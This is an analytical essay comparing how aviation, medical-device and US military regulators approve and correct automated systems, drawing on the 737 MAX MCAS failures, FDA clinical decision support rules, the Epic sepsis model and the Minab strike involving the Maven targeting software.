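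*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gives the most detailed account, based on what officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg anonymously. They described many small failures rather than one. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and U.S. military records still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images had shown walls separating it from the compound since about 2017 and a painted playground since 2018. The order for an overwhelming first day, with more than 1,000 targets, left little time to check each one. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian harm reduction teams by roughly 90 percent, and none of their members reviewed the site.

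The officials also said that some Centcom staff had relied too much on the AI in the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines data from many sources for planning and targeting. Some expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. None of this shows that AI chose the school or misidentified it. By the officials' account, people had mislabeled the site years earlier, and others assumed the software would have caught the mistake.

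At least one person noticed the mistake in time. In 2019 an intelligence analyst saw changes at the site and recorded them in a system that had no connection to the main targeting database. Like United's warning to its own pilots in 1974, the note never reached the people who needed it. A central record of such notes, with someone responsible for resolving each one, might have prevented the strike whether or not the military used AI.

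A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Maven's developer, Palantir, has since added functions to the system that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and that these have already caught some anomalies. The change is useful, but outsiders cannot tell whether it followed from the official findings or how often the new functions miss a stale record. If Maven does not count as a weapon system, the directive's monitoring duty does not cover it either.

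It is also hard to tell whether the findings have changed doctrine. NDTV reported in June that the Pentagon had approved revised targeting rules in April. The rules warn against relying too much on AI without human oversight and include new material on reducing civilian harm. The Joint Staff attributed them to a review lasting several years, and it is unclear whether they reflect anything from Minab. The rules are unclassified, but the Pentagon has not published them.

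A House committee's version of the annual defense bill would require the Pentagon to send the committee the final report within 30 days of its completion. The Pentagon could postpone that deadline by not finishing the report, which the officials involved say has been all but complete for months. Aviation's 24-hour deadline has a similar weakness because it starts only when the company determines what happened, but airlines and the NTSB can report the same event without waiting for that.

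### Wreckage, secrecy and the power to order a correction

At Minab, some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to the officials. It is often much harder to establish what a target was, because the wreckage is in enemy territory and analysts must judge it from the air, perhaps with the same kind of sensor that misled the software. Suppose drones destroy 100 vehicles that they classify as radars, and ten are civilian. If investigators hear about only one in five of these, they will record two errors and estimate an error rate of 2 percent instead of 10. If the developers then retrain the network on images from the strikes, they will label the other eight civilian vehicles as radars and train it to repeat the mistake.

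Armed forces also have good reasons for keeping such records secret. An enemy could exploit a published weakness, as it could published conditions of use, whereas few people could exploit a fault in the 787's generators. A report can also reveal how a spy or satellite obtained intelligence, or contain information that an ally supplied in confidence. People may also speak more openly if they don't expect their words to be published.

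The US services already protect such testimony after serious aircraft accidents. A safety board looks only for ways to prevent another accident, and the services do not use what witnesses tell it in confidence to punish anyone. Its full report stays within the military. A separate legal investigation collects its own evidence and produces a report that the public can usually obtain. But safety boards mostly deal with accidents, such as crashes. When a weapon works but destroys the wrong building, the command that ordered the strike normally investigates, although it can appoint an outsider to lead the investigation, as Centcom did.

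Secrecy can also cover a report that contains little an enemy could use. An Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait on 1 March, and the Army gave their families a report of nearly 400 pages, with more than 50 redacted. According to the Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), the report praises the Army's precautions, although some soldiers had testified to shortcomings, and offers little on how to prevent another such attack. The redacted pages may contain more, but if they don't, the Army did not draw the kind of lessons that the NTSB routinely publishes, even from the deaths of its own soldiers.

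No outside body can order the Pentagon to correct a weapon the way the FAA can order airlines to correct an airplane. Congress can demand documents, change the law and withhold money, but it doesn't decide whether a recognizer needs retraining. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the Minab strike was a war crime, and that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. Its report is not binding, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes, though courts might eventually use it as evidence.

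The services can order corrections themselves, as they do for aircraft. After an Osprey crashed off Japan in November 2023, killing eight American airmen, the US military grounded its Osprey fleet for three months. A service could suspend a faulty recognizer just as quickly and share the findings with security-cleared developers without publishing them. But the Osprey's crew were the service's own people, and the wreckage was recoverable. Most of the people killed by a faulty recognizer would be foreign civilians, whose families have no seat on a safety board and few ways to force an investigation.

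## Who grants approval, and the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA can order airlines to correct an airplane because it neither builds airplanes nor sells tickets. But before an airplane enters service, the agency leaves much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. The FDA's own staff examine companies' evidence, and the Pentagon approves weapons it has ordered and will use.

### Delegation, fees and the military customer

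American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified companies. At Boeing, a unit of about 1,500 employees did this work under the Organization Designation Authorization programme. Boeing paid them, but they acted for the FAA when they found that a design complied with a rule. The FAA office supervising them had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The reviewers came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The FAA had asked them to examine how it certified the MAX's flight controls.

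Most aviation authorities delegate certification work to manufacturers, who employ the people who know a design best. The reviewers accepted delegation in principle, provided the authority stays closely involved. When they reported, only one passenger had been killed on a US airline in more than ten years. For the MAX, the FAA at first let Boeing's unit accept about 40 percent of the certification plans, which set out how a company will show compliance. It later handed over more of them. Engineers in the unit were supposed to try to solve problems there before involving the FAA's experts.

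The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees. Of those who replied, 39 percent perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation.

FDA staff review most device submissions. Accredited outside firms can do the first review of some lower-risk devices, but the agency still decides. Companies pay for part of this work through fees, which they owe whatever the outcome. In the 2025 fiscal year, the standard fee was about $24,000 for a 510(k) and $540,000 for a premarket approval application. Every five years, before Congress renews the fees, the FDA negotiates targets for its review times with the industry. This arrangement gives the agency a reason to be quick,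 but device makers don't decide whether its reviewers get promoted.

| | Airliner | Medical device | US autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designs it | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Usually a contractor |
| Who tests it | Manufacturer, with some FAA test flights | Manufacturer | Contractor and military testers |
| Who reviews the evidence | FAA staff and authorized employees of the manufacturer | FDA staff | Pentagon offices |
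| Who approves it | FAA | FDA | Three senior Pentagon officials, unless exempt |
| Who uses it | Airlines | Clinicians and patients | Armed services |

The Pentagon is more independent of the designer than Boeing's unit was, since contractors build most weapons. But it is also the customer, and has often spent years and billions of dollars on a weapon before the final review.

### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX was a 1960s design with new, larger engines that sat further forward. When the nose was high, the engines produced lift that tended to push it higher. FAA rules require the control column to become harder to pull as the pilot raises the nose towards a stall, but on the MAX the column could start to feel lighter. Boeing's solution was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push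 the nose down.

MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The MAX measured this with two vanes, one on each side of the nose, but on any given flight MCAS used only one. If that vane gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down even though the airplane was flying normally. When the pilots corrected this with their electric trim switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. The version of MCAS that Boeing had already put on the Air Force's KC-46 tanker compared two sensors.

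Pilots normally use the stabilizer to trim an airplane, so that they don't have to keep pulling or pushing on the column. MCAS used the stabilizer to change how the column felt. The Joint Authorities Technical Review considered this a new use that the regulations had not foreseen. The reviewers believed that FAA specialists would probably have asked for a special analysis if they had known the details. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail that pilots move with the column.

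### A stronger MCAS

Boeing first designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed. It could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, and only when the airplane had both a high angle of attack and a strong g-force. Flight tests then showed that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. An airplane can stall at low speed without any unusual g-force, so Boeing dropped the g-force condition. It also raised the limit at low speed to 2.5 degrees, because the stabilizer has less effect in slower air. After these changes, a single false angle-of-attack reading could move the stabilizer about four times as far as the original limit allowed.

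Two senior Boeing managers approved the redesign of MCAS on 30 March 2016. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The House Transportation Committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. One of the managers, chief project engineer Michael Teal, later told the committee's staff that he had not known MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

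After redesigning MCAS, Boeing did not repeat its analysis of single and combined failures, or update the certification plans and a preliminary safety assessment to describe the new low-speed function. The rest of the information about MCAS was scattered among documents revised from those for the previous 737. The FAA had originally kept responsibility for reviewing the MCAS safety documents, but then delegated the review to Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

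In 2015 one of Boeing's authorized employees asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot's trim commands, an authorized employee raised concerns about false readings. Colleagues dismissed the concerns, and the employee did not take them to the FAA.

Boeing also had a financial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per airplane if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the older 737. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system because calling it new might lead to more certification work and training. An authorized employee, who was supposed to represent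 the FAA, accepted this.

### The hazard class and the four seconds

Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS movement as a major failure in ordinary flight and a hazardous one near the edge of the flight envelope. Both classes rank below catastrophic, the worst class. Aviation authorities do not accept a design in which any single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, but they can accept one in which a sufficiently rare single failure has major or hazardous effects. The classification therefore allowed Boeing to rely on one sensor.

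Boeing assumed a probability of 10⁻³ that the airplane would be near the edge of its flight envelope, and multiplied this by the probability that the system failed. Since 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷, a system that failed once in 10,000 hours would meet the limit for a hazardous failure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the 10⁻³ came from FAA guidance on choosing test flights, which was not written for this calculation. Both crashes also began during an ordinary climb after takeoff, when the airplane was not near the edge of its envelope.

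The classification depended on how quickly pilots would respond. Under FAA guidance, test pilots delay their response to a failure, typically allowing one second to recognize it and three to react. Manufacturers came to use these four seconds to predict how quickly airline pilots would respond. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move it 1.08 degrees, which Boeing assumed a pilot could easily overcome. It would reach the full 2.5 degrees in about 9.3 seconds, so a crew that took ten seconds to respond would have to overcome more than twice the movement Boeing had assumed.

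The reviewers found no study that supported the four seconds. The three-second reaction time comes from 1960s guidance, when pilots watched their autopilots constantly. Test pilots also know which failure is coming, unlike airline pilots on a routine flight. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer than the guidance assumed, even when they expected the event. Yet manufacturers had to justify their figure only if they assumed pilots would recognize a failure in less than one second.

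Boeing had its own contrary evidence. In November 2012, before the redesign, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". At least six internal documents recorded this between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorized employees knew about it. No rule required Boeing to tell the FAA, and the House Transportation Committee found no evidence that anyone had.

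### Two crashes and the estimate between them

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Bali fitted a Lion Air 737 MAX with a used, miscalibrated vane that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS activated on the next flight, and the crew regained control only after a third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told them to cut the electric power to the stabilizer. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the stabilizer. The next morning, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610. That flight's captain kept correcting it until he handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections. The airplane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

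Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the single sensor, the assumption about pilots, the missing information in the manual and the badly calibrated vane. The MAX was also supposed to alert its pilots when the two vanes disagreed, but the alert didn't work on more than 80 percent of the fleet. Boeing discovered the fault in August 2017, planned to correct it in 2020, and told neither the FAA nor the airlines until after the crash.

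On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with a runaway stabilizer. It had deleted a reference to MCAS from a draft of the order. In December its analysts estimated that unless Boeing changed MCAS, the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency let the airplane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

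The estimate of 15 crashes covered the whole life of a fleet that the analysts expected to grow to about 4,800 airplanes. If each airplane flew for 30 years, the rate would be 15 / (4,800 × 30), or roughly one crash per 10,000 years of service. About 350 MAX airplanes were flying at the time, so the chance of another crash within a year would have been under 4 percent. An official who trusted the estimate could think there was time to wait a few months for the software, even though that decision looks reckless.

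The estimate assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly, which was too optimistic. Of the two crews known to have faced the failure, one had crashed and the other had needed help from a third pilot. The analysts could expect crews to do better after the FAA's order, but they had little evidence of how much better.

On 10 March 2019 a vane failed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 shortly after takeoff. The crew cut power to the stabilizer, as the order instructed, and then tried to move the stabilizer with a hand wheel, but could not because the wheel becomes harder to turn as speed and mistrim increase. The engineering simulator that the joint reviewers later tried at Boeing did not reproduce the force needed to turn the wheel. The crew restored power, MCAS activated again, and the airplane crashed, killing all 157 people aboard. The NTSB later complained that Ethiopian investigators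 had said too little about the crew's mistakes, such as leaving the engines at takeoff thrust.

### Grounding, redesign and the 2020 law

China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash. The European Union and Canada also acted before the FAA, which grounded it on 13 March. The American grounding lasted 20 months. The FAA's published review (2022) lists the single sensor, the repeated commands and MCAS's authority over the stabilizer as its first three safety issues. The agency also asked an independent team of safety, system and flight-test experts to evaluate the redesign (FAA, *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022).

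MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack vanes and shuts off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it can't push the nose down further than a pilot can counter by pulling back on the column. The FAA also required a working alert and the simulator training that Boeing had worked to avoid.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can maneuver the airplane without a command from the pilot. The FAA must validate assumptions about pilots' behavior before it delegates findings about critical design features. It also approves the people a large manufacturer chooses to act on the agency's behalf, and the law penalizes managers who interfere with their work.

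Congress kept the delegation system. A committee appointed by the Transportation Department had concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective, and the FAA would need many more engineers to replace Boeing's unit. The law also set up a group of experts, which reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated the opportunities for retaliation against these employees. A month earlier, a panel had blown out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight because Boeing had delivered the airplane without the bolts that should have held the panel in place. This was a failure of production rather than design, and the FAA grounded similar airplanes the next day.

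### A false assumption and outside correction

Regulators can certify a design that rests on a false assumption. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the MAX had complied with the regulations, but the joint reviewers warned that compliance does not necessarily ensure safety. Once Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, the hazard classification, the reliance on a single sensor and the limited pilot training all seemed reasonable, and more paperwork based on that assumption would not have prevented the crashes.

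A weapons programme could make a similar mistake. Engineers might justify a less accurate recognizer by assuming that an operator will notice a civilian vehicle and cancel a drone's attack within ten seconds, and every later document could repeat that assumption. To test it, the programme would need to time ordinary operators who are tired, watching several drones and not expecting an error. Timing a specialist who knows that the next vehicle is civilian would be as uninformative as Boeing's four-second figure.

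The correction came mostly from outside Boeing. Even after the Lion Air crash, Boeing recommended that pilots learn about MCAS only from printed material. Foreign regulators grounded the airplane first, and investigators and Congress then obtained documents the FAA had not seen. Republicans on the House committee called its report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the Indonesian investigators and the joint reviewers, who included FAA staff, also criticized the assumption about pilots and the incomplete information about MCAS.

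### The Pentagon's operational testing office

The nearest military equivalent of an outside examiner is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created the post in 1983 because it did not trust the services to judge weapons they wanted to buy. The president appoints the director with the Senate's consent, and the director reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress. A major weapon cannot enter full-rate production until the director has reported on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The weapon's contractor may not run those tests.

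The director can't veto a purchase. The Navy kept buying Littoral Combat Ships for years while the director warned in reports that the ships were unlikely to survive serious combat. But the reports gave Congress a second opinion from people who could see the classified results, and the FAA had no equivalent source of information about MCAS.

The US Department of Defense has the director approve operational test plans for autonomous weapons that are major programmes or otherwise under the office's oversight. A cheap drone that a service buys in large numbers might not be under that oversight. The service would still have to test it, but would judge the results itself. The director also has a representative on the working group that supports the senior reviews, but does not sign the reviews.

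When Hegseth cut the office to 46 people in May 2025, he said an internal review had found redundant and nonessential work there. The office needs fewer people than the services, which run most tests themselves, but it was responsible for more than 200 programmes. The FAA had almost the same number of people overseeing Boeing alone, and the joint reviewers doubted that the 24 engineers among them were enough. With so few staff, the director may have to accept a service's account of its own tests, much as the FAA accepted Boeing's account of MCAS.

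### Waivers of senior review

Under the 2023 directive, only the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the three under secretaries who take part in the senior reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive those reviews for urgent military need. A waiver covers only the senior reviews, so the separate requirements for testing and a legal review by the service still apply. The directive does not define "urgent", set an expiry date for waivers or require anyone to publish the decision.

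The FDA has a similar power for devices in a declared emergency, and used it widely for tests and ventilators during the Covid-19 pandemic. It publishes each emergency authorization with its conditions and can revoke it, as it did for several inaccurate antibody tests. The Pentagon could not always publish as much, but it could give every waiver an end date and require a full review by then. Otherwise a weapon might stay in service for years after the emergency without the three officials ever examining it.

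A count of reviews and waivers would show whether waivers are exceptional, but the directive does not require the Pentagon to publish one. The defense law for the 2025 fiscal year does require the Pentagon to report to Congress through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, which should give the defense committees some idea of how the process works. Congress would also need to know how many weapons the services exempted, because two reviews in ten years could mean that few weapons qualify for review or that the services classify most of them as exempt.

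### The case for reviewers inside the military

Military reviewers have access and expertise that an outside body would lack. They may know which decoys the enemy has, how soldiers really use their equipment and what a unit would have to use if the new weapon were delayed. They can watch classified exercises and question the pilots or gunners who took part. The FAA was outside Boeing, but that didn't help much because its engineers knew too little about MCAS to ask the right questions. Commanders also have a strong interest in a weapon that works, since a bad one can kill friendly forces, as the Patriot killed allied aircrews.

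Boeing's authorized employees had access and expertise too, and some of them asked the right questions about MCAS. But they lacked a safe way to report the answers to someone who did not depend on the airplane's schedule. An officer who reviews a weapon for the military service that wants it could be in the same position.

Some governments have given inspectors access while keeping them more independent. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose experts have security clearances and inspect the plants that make nuclear weapons. The board is independent of the Energy Department, which runs the plants. It can't normally give the department orders, but the department has to respond to its recommendations.

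Britain changed how it approves military aircraft after a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Contractors and officials had prepared a safety case but missed the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led an independent review, found that they had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. In 2010 the Ministry of Defence set up the Military Aviation Authority, which is part of the ministry but separate from the people who buy and fly the aircraft.

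A similar body for autonomous weapons could check whether the test vehicles resembled those in the area of use, whether anyone had timed ordinary operators, and whether a service had described a large change as a small one. It would not have to decide whether a commander needs a particular drone. It would need security clearances and the right to see raw test results, and its staff should not depend on the programme for promotion.

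## What is left to the pilot, the clinician and the commander

Reviewers finish their work before the flight, the consultation or the attack begins. After that, aviation and medicine leave a trained professional in charge. US law exempts some medical software from FDA review because a clinician can check its advice, but only if the clinician can see the basis for that advice. Armed forces make a similar argument about software that proposes targets, since an officer still decides whether to attack, but the Pentagon has no comparable public test for this software.

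### The pilot's final authority

Under 14 CFR 91.3, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft's operation and is "the final authority" on it. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break the general operating rules as far as the emergency requires, and must explain this in writing if the FAA asks. The pilot also decides whether the aircraft is in a condition for safe flight. A captain can therefore refuse to take off in an airplane with a valid certificate, even if the airline wants it to leave.

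Pilots can have final authority and still be expected to follow a machine over their own judgment. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that can instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend. Over Überlingen in southern Germany in July 2002, a controller told a Russian crew to descend while their system was instructing them to climb. They followed the controller. The crew of a cargo Boeing 757 were already descending, as their own system had instructed, and the collision killed all 71 people on the two airplanes. International rules now require pilots to follow the system even if a controller contradicts it, unless that would endanger the airplane. People with time to study the problem decided in advance which instruction pilots should normally follow, but left them an exception.

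Authority is also of little use without the right information. In March 2009 the crew of an Emirates Airbus A340 at Melbourne entered a weight of 262.9 tonnes instead of 362.9 into the laptop they used to calculate takeoff settings. The software gave correct settings for a much lighter airplane. The crew's cross-checks missed the mistake, the tail struck the runway, and the airplane overran the end before it climbed away with 275 people aboard. Aviation authorities normally approve the airline's procedures for using such programs, which depend on the pilots' checks, rather than certifying the programs as part of the airplane. The 737 MAX crews had the same legal authority, but Boeing assumed they would respond within seconds to software that their manual did not describe.

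### Emergency autoland

Garmin's Autoland can land a small airplane without a pilot. A passenger can start it by pressing a guarded button, or it starts by itself when the pilot seems incapacitated. It picks an airport after comparing runways, weather, terrain and fuel, and flies there while a synthetic voice tells controllers what is happening. It then lands by satellite guidance, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines. The FAA first certified it in 2020, on three models. More than 1,700 aircraft in service now have it, according to King Air Magazine.

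The case for letting a machine act alone is very strong here, because the alternative is an airplane that nobody aboard can fly. Even if Autoland crashed on one landing in a hundred, it would save nearly everyone who would otherwise have died, though that rate would be intolerable for an airliner's ordinary automatic landings. Autoland could do more harm by taking over from a healthy pilot, so a pilot can switch it off with the autopilot disconnect button. Apart from the ship's gun facing an incoming missile, weapons that choose their own targets seldom have this justification, because their owners can usually decide not to attack.

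Autoland's first reported use in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025. A King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet over Colorado, according to Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test*. The system activated automatically. The pilots, who were conscious, chose to monitor it rather than disengage it because the flying conditions were complex. It landed them safely near Denver. The FAA said the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025).

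When Garmin Autoland landed a King Air B200, its synthetic voice announced that the pilot was incapacitated. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* first reported the incapacitation as fact, then added that the crew had made a conscious decision. Thurber (2025), in *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*, quotes the operator praising the pilots' "exceptional judgment". Controllers and reporters could not tell from the system's messages whether a person was in charge, and they found out only because the pilots were there to explain. Investigators of a drone strike would have the same difficulty if their only evidence were the drone's log.

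### Clinical software that needs no FDA review

A clinician decides whether to use a device, whether to believe its result and what to do next. Even IDx-DR, which reads retinal photographs without a doctor, leaves the treatment to one. In 2016 Congress went further and made the clinician's judgment a reason not to regulate some software at all. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes software from the definition of a device if it meets four conditions:

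- it does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or sensors;
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or published guidelines;
- it supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease;
- it lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the maker does not intend anyone to "rely primarily" on them.

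Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) gives the full wording of the last condition. A program that warns a doctor that two drugs interact can name them and cite the study that found the interaction, and the doctor can check both in a few minutes. A program that combines dozens of measurements into a risk score, using weights its maker keeps secret, gives the doctor much less to check. The law relies on the clinician to review software that meets all four conditions. Software that fails any of them is a device, and if it could do serious harm, its maker will usually need the FDA's permission to sell it.

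*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), revised on 6 January, explains how the FDA applies the exemption. The 2022 version treated a program as a device if it gave a single recommendation rather than a list of options, partly because people tend to accept what a computer tells them. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against such a program if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. It still considers a clinician facing an urgent decision unlikely to have time for an independent review, so software for such decisions remains a device.

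Critics of the 2022 version, including the chair of the Senate health committee, had argued that some of its conditions had no legal basis. Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) finds that the revision leaves the overall framework intact. But Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA made more than minor changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual. A day later the agency withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026).

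Neither version resolves a weakness in the exemption, which depends on what the maker intends and what the clinician could check rather than on what clinicians do. In a German experiment published in 2023, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggested rating that they believed came from AI. The most experienced were right 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent. All of them had the mammogram in front of them and could review the basis for the suggestion as thoroughly as they liked.

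### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis occurs when the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs, and treatment works best if it starts early. Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital record software, sold a model that used patient records to predict which patients would develop sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. The FDA had not reviewed it, and Epic had published little about how well it worked.

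In June 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external test. They took the scores the model had produced for 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, and compared them with a definition of sepsis based on official criteria. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays. With the alert set at a score of 6, within the range Epic recommended, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
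|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model detected 33 percent of the sepsis cases. It raised an alert in 18 percent of all stays, and only 12 percent of those alerts were correct, so clinicians would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Clinicians had also often begun treatment without the model's help, and only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged had not received antibiotics promptly.

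Researchers often measure such a model's performance by the probability that it scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than one without it. Random guessing would give 0.5. Epic's documents reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63.

Epic replied that the team had not accounted for the tuning that hospitals are supposed to do before they use the model. Even a poor predictor can be useful if it prompts busy staff to look at a patient again, and there is some evidence that the alerts could help. In a randomized trial of about 600 patients at an emergency department in Cleveland, patients whose doctors and pharmacists received the model's alerts got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others.

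In 2022 Epic rebuilt the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. FDA guidance that year listed software that detects sepsis and alerts clinicians as an example of a device, and in 2024 the agency authorized a different company's AI tool for sepsis through the De Novo route. Another Michigan study, also from 2024, found that Epic's original model did little better than chance when researchers counted only scores from before doctors began acting on their own suspicions, so the model may have been partly detecting that doctors already suspected sepsis.

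Clinicians could notice false alarms more easily than missed cases. A nurse who goes to a patient's bed and finds no sign of infection has evidence that the alert was false. When the model misses a case, the nurse has no alert to review. Finding the 1,709 cases without an alert required comparing thousands of records. A targeting officer could likewise question a proposed target, but would have more trouble noticing that a clinic was missing from the map.

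### Targeting software outside the directive

DoD Directive 3000.09 does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems", however autonomous they are. It does cover semi-autonomous weapons, including those that find possible targets and point them out to an operator. The directive therefore requires realistic testing and an understandable display for a radar recognizer in a drone. It may require neither if the same recognizer runs on a headquarters computer that sends proposed targets to an officer, although a mistake in either case could destroy a clinic.

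Operators can also start using software for targeting after its approval. Assaad and Dorsey describe how Project Maven was first a tool for analysing video, but operators experimented with it and began using it for targeting. They call this "intention creep" and argue that it should trigger a new legal review. According to CSIS, in March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven's successor, the Maven Smart System, a formal program and effectively the backbone of its effort to link the services' networks.

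Most targeting software would not qualify for the medical exemption, because it analyses images and signals and officers often use it under time pressure. If medical law applied, somebody other than the user would have to judge such software before it was used. Assaad and Dorsey warn that developers have built targeting software outside the normal discipline of systems engineering. They also think Lavender and Gospel, two systems Israel reportedly used to generate targets in Gaza, could pass a formal legal review, because the main problem was how people used them.

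Showing an officer the basis for a recommendation may not be enough either. At Minab, US records listed the school as a military facility, so an officer who asked why it was on the target list would have found a record that supported the recommendation. To catch the mistake, the officer would have needed a recent satellite image or someone who knew the site. An independent review in war therefore has to test the data as well as the reasoning, whereas a doctor can often check the data by examining the patient.

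Such reviews take time, but commanders partly control how much is available. Suppose that checking one target against fresh sources takes 20 minutes. A list of 1,000 targets would take about 333 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 42 analysts. That is a large team, but the US military could assemble it, at least when it chooses the day the war starts. Four analysts working the same shift would have less than two minutes for each target.

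### "In the loop" and the 2026 targeting doctrine

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", NDTV reported. The official added that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". The same day, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, announced new AI agents for targeting and promised to keep human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision".

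The joint targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April includes a new chapter on the future, according to Bloomberg, which obtained the unpublished text. The chapter describes an expected move from current practice, "in which a human initiates actions", towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also states that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

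The official was describing the present and the chapter is about the future, so both accounts can be true. The difference matters most when people are too busy to respond. Suppose software proposes 100 attacks and an officer has time to examine 60. If each attack needs the officer's order, the other 40 don't happen, but if the software starts each attack unless the officer stops it, they go ahead without anyone having judged them. The Pentagon could describe the officer as supervising the system in both cases.

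An appendix to the doctrine warns that automation does not replace "human thinking", and commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their area, whatever tools they use. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not provide them.

A commander can be made responsible for using software without being given a way to judge it. Captains are responsible for their airplanes, but they get a flight manual, training and the right to refuse a flight. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI come closest to promising commanders something similar. They call for "transparent and auditable" methods and for personnel to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, but do not specify what an officer must be able to check before acting on a proposed target.

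### Widening the definition of a weapon

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS want the Pentagon to count software as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs inside a munition or commands one from elsewhere. They argue that the decision to strike is moving from the drone to the software that directs many drones. They describe indefinite caution as "not a neutral posture" and want the military to experiment with autonomy now.

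Their definition would close one gap by making it clear that a program at headquarters that ordered drones to attack on its own would need senior review. But it keeps the directive's test of "without further intervention", so software that only proposes targets would still not be covered, even if officers approved every proposal within seconds. Bondar and Mande also write that the directive should cover any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill". Read literally, this much broader wording could include a program that schedules fuel deliveries, and senior officials would have far too much to review.

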